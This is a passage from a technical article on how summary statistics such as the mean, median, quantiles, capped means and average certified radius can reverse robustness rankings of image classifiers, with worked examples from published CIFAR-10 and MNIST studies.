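E[min(c(X), T)] = ∫₀^T R(ε) dε.

Any robustness beyond T counts as T. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called restricted mean survival time, to compare treatments whose relative benefit changes over time. The quantity suits attack-based measurements because an input counts as T if the attack fails at every size up to T, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what larger size would have succeeded.

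The cap matters as much for the capped mean as ε does for robust accuracy. The models tie when the cap is 1 or less. B has the higher capped mean for caps between 1 and 7, A for caps between 7 and 11, and B again above 11. A's lead is small, reaching a maximum of 0.4 at a cap of 9.

The average of the worst share p of inputs is

W(p) = (1/p) ∫₀^p Q(t) dt.

With ten images and p = 0.2, the average of the worst fraction p is the average of the two lowest values. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how fragile the images below the cut-off are. If the robustness of A's two worst images fell from 1 to 0.1, the third-lowest value would still be 2, but the average of the worst 20% would fall from 1 to 0.1. Values above the cut-off don't affect this average.

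### When the choice of summary cannot matter

Model M first-order stochastically dominates model N if R_M(ε) ≥ R_N(ε) at every ε, with strict inequality for at least one ε. In that case, any summary that never falls when a per-input value rises ranks M at least as high as N.

To prove this, let m₁ ≤ … ≤ m_K and n₁ ≤ … ≤ n_K be the sorted values for M and N. Suppose that m_k < n_k at some rank k. At ε = n_k, at least K − k + 1 of N's images are robust, because its values from rank k upwards are all at least n_k. At most K − k of M's images are robust, because its k lowest values are all below n_k. M would then have lower robust accuracy than N at this ε, which contradicts dominance. M's value is therefore at least as high as N's at every rank, so we can turn N's list into M's by raising some values and lowering none. Any summary that never falls when a value rises must then be at least as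 high for M as for N.

The same argument works for continuous distributions, with quantiles in place of ranks. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) express first-order dominance in terms of quantiles, where the better model's quantile is at least as high as the other's at every level. They apply it to scores for language models' outputs, such as toxicity, but the same mathematics applies to critical epsilons.

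All nine summaries in the table meet the condition, so when one model's curve dominates another's, the two models can tie on a summary, but their order cannot reverse. They cannot tie on the mean, because a curve that is never lower and somewhere higher has more area beneath it.

Some published measures do not meet the condition. Bastani and colleagues defined adversarial severity as the mean robustness of only those inputs whose robustness is at or below ε, so it can fall when a model improves. For model A at ε = 5, it is the average of 1, 1 and 2, or 1.33. If the third image improved from 2 to 6, it would drop out of the average, and severity would fall to 1. Averaging over only the successful attacks has the same defect.

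Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, to penalize inconsistency, can also rank a dominated model higher. For example, a model with values 5, 5, 5 and 9 dominates one with values 5, 5, 5 and 5, but it scores only 4.27 (a mean of 6 minus a standard deviation of 1.73), while the dominated model scores 5.

### When the curves cross

Two curves cross if each is strictly higher than the other at some ε. Robust accuracy gives opposite rankings at those two values of ε.

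Quantiles can also disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose R_M(ε) > R_N(ε), and let σ be a share that is at least 1 − R_M(ε) but less than 1 − R_N(ε). At most a share σ of M's inputs have critical epsilons below ε, so M's σ-quantile is at least ε. More than a share σ of N's inputs do, so N's σ-quantile is less than ε. Applying this argument on each side of a crossing gives two quantiles that rank the models in opposite orders. In the ten-image example, A has the higher median, but B has the higher second-lowest and second-highest values.

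Risse and colleagues give an example with two decision boundaries that both separate the training data perfectly. One is smooth, passing within ε of half the points and staying more than 2ε away from the other half. The other is wavy, and every point lies between ε and 2ε away from it. For perturbations up to ε, the wavy boundary has a robust accuracy of 100% and the smooth one 50%. For perturbations up to 2ε, the wavy boundary has 0% and the smooth one still has 50%.

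Curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of positive thresholds, there is a data distribution with two classifiers, A and B, such that A has lower robust error at every threshold in the first set and B has lower robust error at every threshold in the second. Their proof puts all the data on a number line, with class 0 on the left and class 1 on the right. Each classifier is a single boundary in the wide gap between the classes, so both are perfectly accurate.

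In an example with seven inputs, the left classifier is more robust at 2 and 6, and the right classifier is more robust at 4 and 8.

```
     class 0                                  class 1
 -15 -15    -11 -11    |               |    9     13 13
                      -8               8
                     left            right
                   boundary        boundary
```

The class 0 inputs are 3, 3, 7 and 7 away from the left boundary but at least 19 from the right one. The class 1 inputs are 1, 5 and 5 away from the right boundary but at least 17 from the left one. For thresholds up to 8, only class 0 inputs can fail on the left classifier and only class 1 inputs can fail on the right one, so the drops in the two curves can be placed independently.

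| ε | Left classifier, robust inputs | Right classifier, robust inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 4 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The right classifier loses one input first. After that, the classifiers take turns losing two, and each loss puts the classifier that suffers it one input behind. Adding more inputs at suitable distances continues the pattern for as many thresholds as we like. (The printed proof has two slips, in which classifier is which and in where some of the inputs lie, but the construction works once they are corrected.)

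The theorem shows that crossings are possible, but not how common they are or how large the differences are. If the ranking reverses many times, at least one of the leads must be small. Suppose that two equally accurate models take turns leading at m successive thresholds, each time by at least g percentage points. One curve must fall by at least g before the first threshold, and then the two must take turns falling by at least 2g between each threshold and the next. By the last threshold, the curve that is behind has fallen by at least m·g. Since no curve can fall by more than 100 percentage points, g is at most 100/m. With four thresholds, the smallest lead is at most 25 percentage points, and with twenty it is at most 5. Two curves whose ranking changes many times are therefore probably similar.

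### A crossing in one norm but not in another

Risse and colleagues also give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under the ℓ2 norm but not under ℓ∞. Changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve, as Göpfert and colleagues had shown, but the amount depends on the classifier's weights, so it can differ between two classifiers. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies every critical epsilon by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all d weights are equal in size. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, the factor ranges from 1 to about 55.

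Two points, (3, 2) and (6, 2), are enough to show the effect with two classifiers that label both points correctly. The first classifier outputs "positive" if x₁ > 0, and the second if x₁ + x₂ > 0. The factor is 1 for the first and √2 for the second.

| Point | x₁ alone, ℓ∞ | Sum, ℓ∞ | x₁ alone, ℓ2 | Sum, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.54 |
| (6, 2) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.66 |

Under ℓ∞, the classifier that uses x₁ alone is more robust on both points, so it dominates and all the summaries agree. Under ℓ2, it has the lower minimum but the higher maximum, so the curves cross. Dominance under one norm therefore doesn't guarantee that the summaries agree under another.

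### When the mean and the median disagree

The mean and the median can rank two models differently only if the curves cross, but even then they may agree. For example, if we replace B's two highest values with 10, its mean falls to 5.8 and its median stays at 5. Both are now lower than A's, although the curves still cross.

What matters is how far each model's mean lies from its median. A's mean is 1.5 below its median, because three fragile images pull it down. B's is 3 above, because two very robust images pull it up. Together these differences come to 4.5, which outweighs A's lead of 2.5 in the median. In general, if M has the higher median, N has the higher mean exactly when

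(mean_N − median_N) − (mean_M − median_M) > median_M − median_N.

A distribution's mean is never more than one standard deviation from its median. So if two models' medians differ by more than the sum of the two distributions' standard deviations, the means rank the models in the same order as the medians.

The log-normal distribution, which fits some digit classifiers roughly, makes the condition more concrete. If the logarithm of the critical epsilon has mean μ and standard deviation s, then

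median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + s²/2), σ-quantile = e^(μ + s·z).

Here z is the point below which a share σ of a standard bell curve lies. It is 0 for the median and −1.645 for σ = 0.05. The log-spread s measures how widely the values vary in relative terms. As s increases, the mean rises, low quantiles fall, and the median stays the same.

Consider two models with medians of 0.05 and 0.04.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
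|---|---|---|
| Log-spread s | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Mean | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| 0.05-quantile | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 94% | 61% |
| Robust accuracy at 16/255 | 22% | 31% |

The wide model has the higher mean, even though its 0.05-quantile is less than a third of the narrow model's. The curves cross where both models have the same quantile at the same z, which is z = ln(0.05/0.04)/(0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.37. There, ε ≈ 0.056 (about 14/255) and both models have a robust accuracy of about 36%. Log-normal curves with different log-spreads always cross exactly once. With equal log-spreads, the model with the higher median is dominant.

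If model 1 has the higher median, model 2 has the higher mean exactly when

s₂² − s₁² > 2 ln(median₁/median₂).

For the two models in the table, 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 is greater than 2 ln 1.25 ≈ 0.45, so the mean and the median rank them differently. When this happens with two log-normal models, the model with the lower median must be the wider one, so it is also behind at every quantile below the median. The low quantiles therefore give the same ranking as the median. In the ten-image example, B is ahead on both the mean and the low quantiles and A is ahead only on the median, which is impossible for two log-normal distributions.

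A log-spread of 0.9 is probably high for the digit classifiers that Bosman and colleagues measured. The mean and standard deviation of their nine-layer network would give a log-spread of about 0.5 if its values were log-normal. For two networks with log-spreads of 0.3 and 0.5, the mean and the median give different rankings only if the network with the larger log-spread has the lower median, by a factor of less than 1.08. The median and the 0.05-quantile give different rankings whenever that network has the higher median, by a factor of less than 1.39. For distributions of this kind, the choice between a typical value and a low quantile is therefore more likely to change the ranking than the choice between the mean and the median.

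These factors are only a rough guide, because many networks depart from the log-normal shape, especially after adversarial training. The same caution applies to one of the two methods Kielhöfer and colleagues use to estimate the robustness margin, which assumes a log-normal shape to reduce the number of images needed. The estimated low quantile then depends mostly on the bulk of the images, so a few exceptionally fragile ones may hardly affect it.

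### Second-order dominance

When curves cross, a weaker form of dominance may still settle some of the comparisons. Model M has second-order stochastic dominance over model N if its capped mean is at least as high at every cap, and higher at one or more. Nitsure and colleagues define it by the area under the cumulative distribution F, which must be no larger for M up to any point T. The two definitions agree because F = 1 − R, so

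∫₀^T F(ε) dε = T − ∫₀^T R(ε) dε = T − E[min(c(X), T)].

They also give a third equivalent form, in which M's average over the worst share p of inputs is at least as high as N's for every p. This average is the mean when p is 1 and approaches the minimum as p shrinks towards zero, so second-order dominance guarantees that M's mean and minimum are both at least as high as N's. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because if every quantile is at least as high for M, every average of quantiles is too.

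A hypothetical model C has critical epsilons 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its curve crosses A's, but the sum of its lowest k values is greater than A's for every k from 1 to 10, so C has second-order dominance over A. C has a higher mean (6.4 against 6.0) and a higher average over its worst two images (4 against 1), but A has a higher median (7.5 against 6) and higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (50% against 30%).

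Second-order dominance does not guarantee higher values, even at low quantiles. The values 3 and 3 have second-order dominance over 1 and 4 because their minimum is 3 rather than 1 and their mean is 3 rather than 2.5, but their second-lowest value is 3 rather than 4. A claim about a robustness margin or about accuracy at one ε therefore needs its own comparison.

Anyone who prefers more robustness to less will prefer a model to any other that it first-order dominates. If they also think an extra unit of robustness is worth at least as much on a fragile input as on a robust one, second-order dominance is enough for them to prefer it. Economists call such preferences risk-averse.

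Models A and B have no second-order dominance in either direction, as their worst-share averages show.

| Share of inputs, from the worst up | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

B has the higher mean and the higher average over the worst 20% of inputs. But a user who sees no value in robustness beyond 10/255 should prefer A, which has the higher mean when larger values are capped at 10/255. An evaluator who reported only the first two summaries would miss this and might conclude that B is better for any risk-averse user.

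When two curves cross only once, the model that is ahead at small ε has second-order dominance if its mean is at least as high as the other's. Its lead in the capped mean grows until the crossing and then shrinks, ending at the difference between the means, so the lead is never negative if that difference is zero or more. The narrow log-normal model does not meet this condition because its mean is lower, 0.052 against 0.060. If the wide model's median were 0.034, its mean would be about 0.051, and the narrow model would meet the condition.

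Dominance at every level is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues also measure how close one model comes to dominating the other. For first-order dominance, they square the difference between the two models' quantiles at each level and compute the share of the total that comes from levels where the supposedly better model does worse. This violation ratio is 0 if that model dominates at every level and 1 if the other does. When comparing only two models, they rank the one with a ratio below 0.5 first.

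For B over A, the squared differences at the ten ranks add up to 334, of which 27 comes from the five ranks where A is ahead. The ratio is therefore 0.08, so B appears close to dominating A, although A is ahead at half the ranks. The two largest differences, 11 and 13, account for 87% of the total after squaring, which makes the ratio even more sensitive than the mean to a few very robust inputs. Capping all values at 10 raises the ratio for B over A to 0.59 and puts A first.

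## Reversals found in trained models

Changing the summary reverses the robustness ranking of some trained networks. Most published reversals are between robust accuracy at two values of ε, or between a low quantile and a typical value such as the mean. Clear disagreements between the mean and the median are much harder to find.

### Five networks for CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had released. All five have the same small architecture, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but their training differs:

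- Standard training takes no account of robustness.
- Adversarial training uses adversarial examples produced by PGD.
- Robust-loss training minimizes a provable upper limit on the training error that any perturbation within the budget can cause.
- Margin training adds to adversarial training a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.
- Universal margin training applies such a penalty under two norms at once, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (the sum of all absolute changes).

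They attacked the networks with PGD on the full test set of 10,000 images. The table gives the robust error, which includes images that a network gets wrong without any attack.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Universal margin | 54% | 74% | 91% |

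Adversarial training has the lowest error of all the methods at an ℓ∞ threshold of 1/255, but the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. Either threshold is defensible, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 at thresholds up to 10/255.

Five networks make ten pairs, and six of the pairs keep the same order at all three thresholds. Standard training is always last, and universal margin training is always behind both robust-loss and margin training. The other four pairs reverse, but two of these reversals depend on a one-percentage-point difference at one threshold, which may be little more than rounding. The other two are larger, and both involve adversarial training. It leads robust-loss training by 5 points at 1/255 but trails it by 11 at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255. It leads margin training by 4 points at 1/255 but trails it by 5 at 4/255 and 8 at 8/255.

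These errors were measured with attacks, so the true errors may be higher. To remove the reversal between adversarial and robust-loss training, a better attack would have to break either another 5% of the images on the adversarially trained network at 1/255, without breaking more on the other, or another 11% on the robust-loss network at 4/255 and another 19% at 8/255. Neither is impossible, since Risse and colleagues ran PGD with a software library's default settings, but either would be a large underestimate for networks this small. The adversarially trained network's lead at 1/255 may also partly reflect better accuracy on unperturbed images.

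The same figures show a reversal between quantiles. If misclassified images count as zero, adversarial training has the higher 0.4-quantile (at least 1/255, versus below 1/255 for robust-loss training), while robust-loss training has the higher 0.6-quantile (at least 4/255, versus below 4/255 for adversarial training). The median lies between these two quantiles, and the three thresholds don't determine which network's median is higher.

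Risse and colleagues also found a crossing under the ℓ2 norm. They compared the universal margin network with a margin-trained network whose ℓ2 training budget was 0.1. The margin-trained network was more robust at an ℓ2 size of 3/255 (about 0.012) but less robust at 0.1, its training budget. By contrast, a margin-trained network with an ℓ∞ budget had a better curve than the universal network under both norms, even though universal training aims at robustness in every norm.

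### One pair of digit classifiers, three verdicts

Bosman and colleagues measured the robustness of 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks using proofs instead of attacks. One network, `net`, has three layers and 669,000 parameters. Another, `relu_4_1024`, has four layers and 2.9 million parameters. The following values are proved lower limits for the training images that each network classifies correctly.

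| Summary | `net` | `relu_4_1024` | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.013 | 0.005 | `net` |
| Robust accuracy at 0.012 | 100% | 93% | `net` |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 49% | 66% | `relu_4_1024` |
| Median | below 0.04 | above 0.04, the highest of the 12 | `relu_4_1024` |
| Mean | 0.042 | 0.073 | `relu_4_1024` |

Other papers often use a threshold of 0.012, at which `net` looks perfectly robust. But its robustness values are close together, and by 0.04 half its images are no longer robust. The values for `relu_4_1024` are more spread out, with a few very fragile images and many robust ones.

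Time-outs are unlikely to explain the reversal, because the verification gaps for these networks are small. The reversal also doesn't depend on leaving out misclassified images. Of the first 100 training images, `net` misclassifies one and `relu_4_1024` misclassifies seven, so counting those as failures would widen the lead of `net` at 0.012 and narrow the lead of `relu_4_1024` at 0.04 from 17 points to about 12. But Bosman and colleagues chose this pair and these thresholds as an illustration, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

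Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the same two networks at the 0.05-quantile and reached a third verdict, that the networks are equally robust. They used a larger sample of 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, again leaving out any that a network misclassified. "Equally robust" here means that, even with 850 measurements per network, the ranges of plausible values for the two quantiles overlapped. On the smaller sample in the table, `net` would have looked more robust, since its 0.05-quantile is at least 0.013 and that of `relu_4_1024` is at most 0.011. The two results are compatible because the 0.05-quantile of 93 images depends on about the five lowest values.

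The third network in their comparison, `net_256x4`, gives a clearer reversal. Its 0.05-quantile is lower than that of `net`, but its mean in Bosman and colleagues' sample is higher, 0.072 against 0.042. A user who can accept failures on 5% of images should prefer `net`, although ranking by the mean would put `net_256x4` ahead.

### All 66 pairs

The 12 networks form 66 pairs, and the minimum and the mean often rank the two networks in a pair differently. On the training images, 11 pairs tie on at least one of these summaries. In 37 of the remaining 55, the network with the higher minimum has the lower mean. This can't happen when one curve dominates the other, so at least 37 of the 66 pairs of curves cross. On the test images, the two summaries disagree on 26 of 54 untied pairs.

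Some of these crossings may involve only a single image, because each network's minimum comes from its least robust image. `net_256x4` shares the lowest minimum of the 12 networks on the training images, at 0.001, but has the highest on the test images, at 0.011. The count shows that dominance is far from guaranteed even among small, similarly trained networks, but it gives little indication of how far apart the curves are on either side of a crossing.

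The curves of `relu_4_1024` and `net_256x6`, the networks with the two highest medians, cross in the middle of the distribution. Below 0.06, `relu_4_1024` is more robust, and from 0.08 upwards `net_256x6` is. The curves of `relu_4_1024` and `nn`, the network with the lowest median, don't cross. `relu_4_1024` is ahead throughout, so the choice of summary can't reverse their order. (The caption of the figure showing these two comparisons describes them the wrong way round, but the text and the labels on the plots agree.)

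### The mean against the median

Bosman and colleagues don't print the medians, but they identify the networks with the highest, second-highest and lowest. This is enough to order 30 of the 66 pairs of networks by median. The mean gives the same order for 28 of those 30.

Both exceptions involve `net_256x6`. It has the second-highest median, but its mean of 0.071 is below the 0.072 of both `relu_9_200` and `net_256x4`. The 0.001 gap is half a grid step, too small to treat as a real difference between the networks. On 400 other training images, `net_256x6` had a mean of 0.069, above `relu_9_200` at 0.067 but below `net_256x4` at 0.072. Without medians for those 400 images, it isn't clear whether either exception persists.

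The mean almost always ranks these networks in the same order as the median where both orders are known, but often ranks them differently from the minimum, much as the log-normal calculations suggested.

Papers on attacks that search for the smallest perturbation are the obvious place to look for more cases, but they don't all report the same summary. *PDPGD* (2021) compares attacks by the average size of the perturbations they find, while *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports median ℓ2 sizes and robust accuracy. There is no clear known case where the mean and the median rank two trained models differently, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

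A small disagreement in an attack paper would be weak evidence anyway, because a better attack can change the averages substantially. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, the ℓ1 attack introduced in *PDPGD* lowered the average perturbation size from 3.48, the next-best attack's result, to 2.32, cutting the network's apparent robustness by a third. A difference of a few per cent between two networks' averages is therefore too small to rank them reliably.

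### Networks trained with different budgets

Adversarial training can produce much larger reversals than those among the conventional digit classifiers. Bosman and colleagues used the same single-step and PGD training on the `relu_4_1024` architecture as on their least robust architecture, then attacked each network with PGD.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
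|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Single-step, budget 0.2 | 97.8% | 64.7% | 15.4% |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 78.2% | 68.0% | 63.2% |

The single-step network starts almost 20 points ahead of the PGD-trained one and ends 48 points behind. At 0.2, they are about three points apart. An evaluator who tested only at 0.2 could reasonably choose the single-step network for its better ordinary accuracy, without seeing that its robustness collapses just beyond its training budget. Overfitting to the training budget would produce this kind of crossing.

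The proved limits confirm that the single-step network is more robust at small ε. It classified all of the first 100 test images correctly, and the verifier proved every one robust up to at least ε = 0.017. The PGD-trained network classified only 77 correctly, so its robust accuracy at that ε can't exceed 77%. Among correctly classified images, the single-step network has the higher minimum lower limit (0.017 against 0.007), but the PGD-trained network has the higher mean (0.290 against 0.223). If misclassified images count as zero, both means are 0.223.

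The evidence that the PGD-trained network leads at 0.3 is weaker, because it comes from the same type of attack that the network trained against. Another attack might reduce the network's 63.2%, but the reversal would disappear only if that attack succeeded on about three quarters of the images where PGD failed.

Reversals this large are unusual even in the same study. Bosman and colleagues give PGD results at two thresholds for 24 adversarially trained networks, eight for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The thresholds are 0.2 and 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 and 8/255 for the other two. Comparing only networks for the same dataset gives 84 pairs, of which 5 change order between the two thresholds:

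| Dataset | Pairs | Reversed between thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 28 | 2 |

In four of the five reversals, neither network leads by more than six points. In the fifth, on MNIST, the single-step `relu_4_1024` leads the PGD-trained version of `nn` by 64.7% to 62.3% at a threshold of 0.2 and trails it by 15.4% to 51.9% at 0.3. There are few reversals overall partly because the larger threshold is at most twice the smaller, and both are too high to cover the range where ordinary accuracy matters most.

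Different summaries can also agree on which model is more robust. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) introduced an attack that lengthens the perturbation slightly whenever the current image is still classified correctly and shortens it whenever the image is already adversarial. With as few as 100 steps, the attack gives results close to those of much slower ones, which made it practical to use in training. Networks trained on its adversarial examples took a larger average ℓ2 perturbation to fool than networks trained with an established adversarial training method. They also had higher robust accuracy at a fixed budget, 87.2% against 67.3% on MNIST at an ℓ2 size of 1.5, and 67.6% against 56.1% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5. The ranking could still reverse at another budget, but agreement between the average and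 one budget makes it less dependent on the choice of summary.

### Larger models

*Adversarial Frontiers* gives the most recent count of ranking changes among models like those on current leaderboards. It ranks defences by robust accuracy against AutoAttack, both at the RobustBench reference value of ε and away from it. Nearly every defence changes position. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models move by at least two.

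These shifts imply a minimum number of reversed pairs. Ignoring ties, a model that moves two places must change order with at least two others. If all ten ImageNet models do so, that makes at least 20 changes of order. Each reversed pair is counted at most twice, once for each model, so at least 10 of the 45 pairs must reverse at some ε. The same reasoning gives at least 43 reversed pairs for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2.

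That ImageNet rate is much higher than the 5 in 84 among Bosman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the leaderboard count follows rankings as ε moves away from a reference value, while the other compares only two thresholds. Leaderboard models also probably have closer scores at the reference ε, since their developers compete on those scores, so a small change is enough to swap their ranks.

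A shift of several places in the ranking need not mean a large difference in robustness. At a large enough ε, every model's robust accuracy approaches zero, so the order can depend on gaps of a fraction of a percentage point or on AutoAttack's uneven errors.

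## Average certified radius: how a mean misled a line of research

Complete verifiers cannot handle large networks, but a method called randomized smoothing can still establish a lower limit on robustness for each input. From 2020 onwards, researchers often summarized these limits by their mean, the average certified radius (ACR). *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argued that this practice had steered training methods towards images that were already easy, and that the field should drop ACR. Its results show that models with higher ACR often had lower accuracy at small perturbation sizes, but some of its arguments are weaker than they look.

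### From votes to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which outputs the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every colour value. (In this section σ is always this noise level, not the share in a quantile.) Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the procedure that most later work uses:

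1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify N new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit on p, the probability that f gives a noisy copy the candidate label. At the usual setting, α = 0.001, the limit is too high in at most one run in a thousand.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, output the label with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

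Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of about 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier therefore keeps its label under every perturbation of ℓ2 length below 0.63.

The formula comes from a worst case. Perturbing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the move is

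Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). If f really is linear, this radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For a neural network it is only a lower limit on the smoothed classifier's critical epsilon.

Even if all N copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit on p is α^(1/N), which is less than 1. With N = 100,000 the limit is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so no input can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, however robust it is. Certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs with the correct label and a certified radius of at least r, therefore drops to zero at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and at about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

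ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting mistakes and abstentions as zero. Because radii are limited to 3.8σ, ACR is much like a capped mean, except that the noise level and the number of samples set the cap.

### The last few votes

The radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Its slope with respect to p is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.

| Lower limit on p | Radius | Slope |
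|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |
| 0.99993 | 3.81σ | about 3,600σ |

After allowing for sampling error, Sun and colleagues find that raising the true p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, and all of that gain comes after p passes 0.5. (They describe the slope near 0.5 as close to zero. It is actually 2.5σ, but the slope near the cap is still more than a thousand times larger.)

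Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), who introduced ACR in *MACER*, had already encountered this steepness in training, where maximizing the radius directly made the gradients explode. Their training loss stops rewarding increases in an image's radius once it reaches 4σ. That cap is just above the largest radius an evaluator can certify with 100,000 samples, so the loss rewards larger radii over almost the same range as ACR does.

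The zero for every p below 0.5 is partly a product of the standard procedure, which treats all the other labels as a single rival. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use a version that estimates the runner-up's share separately:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If the top label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, bounding both shares gives a radius of 0.46σ before any allowance for sampling error, whereas the standard procedure abstains. Bounding several shares at once requires wider confidence intervals. Still, some of the hard images that add nothing to ACR have some robustness.

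### A classifier that ignores its input

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always outputs the same label can reach any ACR, given enough samples. With K labels, the most common one is correct for at least 1/K of the test set. A classifier that always outputs it has p = 1 on those inputs, so

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

and the right side grows without limit as N increases. (The printed proof inverts the fraction that gives the required N, but the argument holds.)

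However, this growth is too slow for a constant classifier to top a ten-class leaderboard in practice. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, a constant classifier with σ = 0.5 has an ACR of only 0.19 at N = 100,000, while ordinary training on noisy images reaches 0.562. To match 0.760, the best published value in the paper's comparison, the constant classifier would need more than 10⁵² votes per image.

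With two equally common classes, the problem appears at realistic sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct label on every input, both at σ = 1. The last row of the table below extends their example to the usual sample size.

| Samples N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p = 0.9 everywhere | Higher ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | constant |
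| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | constant |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | constant |

The ranking reverses twice as N increases, although neither classifier changes. At N = 50, the lower confidence limit for the second classifier is only about 0.71, well below 0.9. At N = 100, the limit is 0.78 and the second classifier moves ahead. As N increases further, its radius can only approach 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius on its half of the inputs keeps growing, so the constant classifier eventually moves ahead again.

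The gaps at 100 and 200 samples are below 0.01. The figures assume that exactly 90% of the votes go to the correct label on every input, and random variation in the votes could shift the second classifier's ACR by a similar amount, so the exact budgets at which the order changes are only illustrative. At 100,000 samples the order is not in doubt, and the classifier that is wrong on half of all inputs has a much higher ACR than the one that is right on all of them.

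### What training for a higher ACR did

The simplest way to prepare a base classifier for smoothing is to train it on images with added Gaussian noise, which is called Gaussian training. Later methods include SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training, and CAT-RS, which uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues compared Gaussian training with five later methods and one of their own on CIFAR-10. The table shows the certified accuracy of four of the seven methods at σ = 0.5.

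| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

From top to bottom, ACR rises and accuracy at r = 0 falls. The trade-off is larger at σ = 1, where CAT-RS raises ACR from 0.534 to 0.815 but lowers accuracy at r = 0 from 51.5% to 43.2%. The later methods leave more images with p near 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more with p near 0.

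Comparing seven methods at each of three noise levels gives 63 pairs. The curves cross in 54 of them, with each method ahead at one or more of the listed radii. Some of these crossings depend on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, but in all 18 pairs that include Gaussian training, that method is ahead at r = 0 and behind at the largest certifiable radius listed.

Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy images (p above 0.5) and hard images (p below 0.5) influence the model's parameters, using average gradient size as a proxy. The ratio of the easy-image average to the hard-image average was 0.45 under Gaussian training, between 0.78 and 1.00 for three later methods, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

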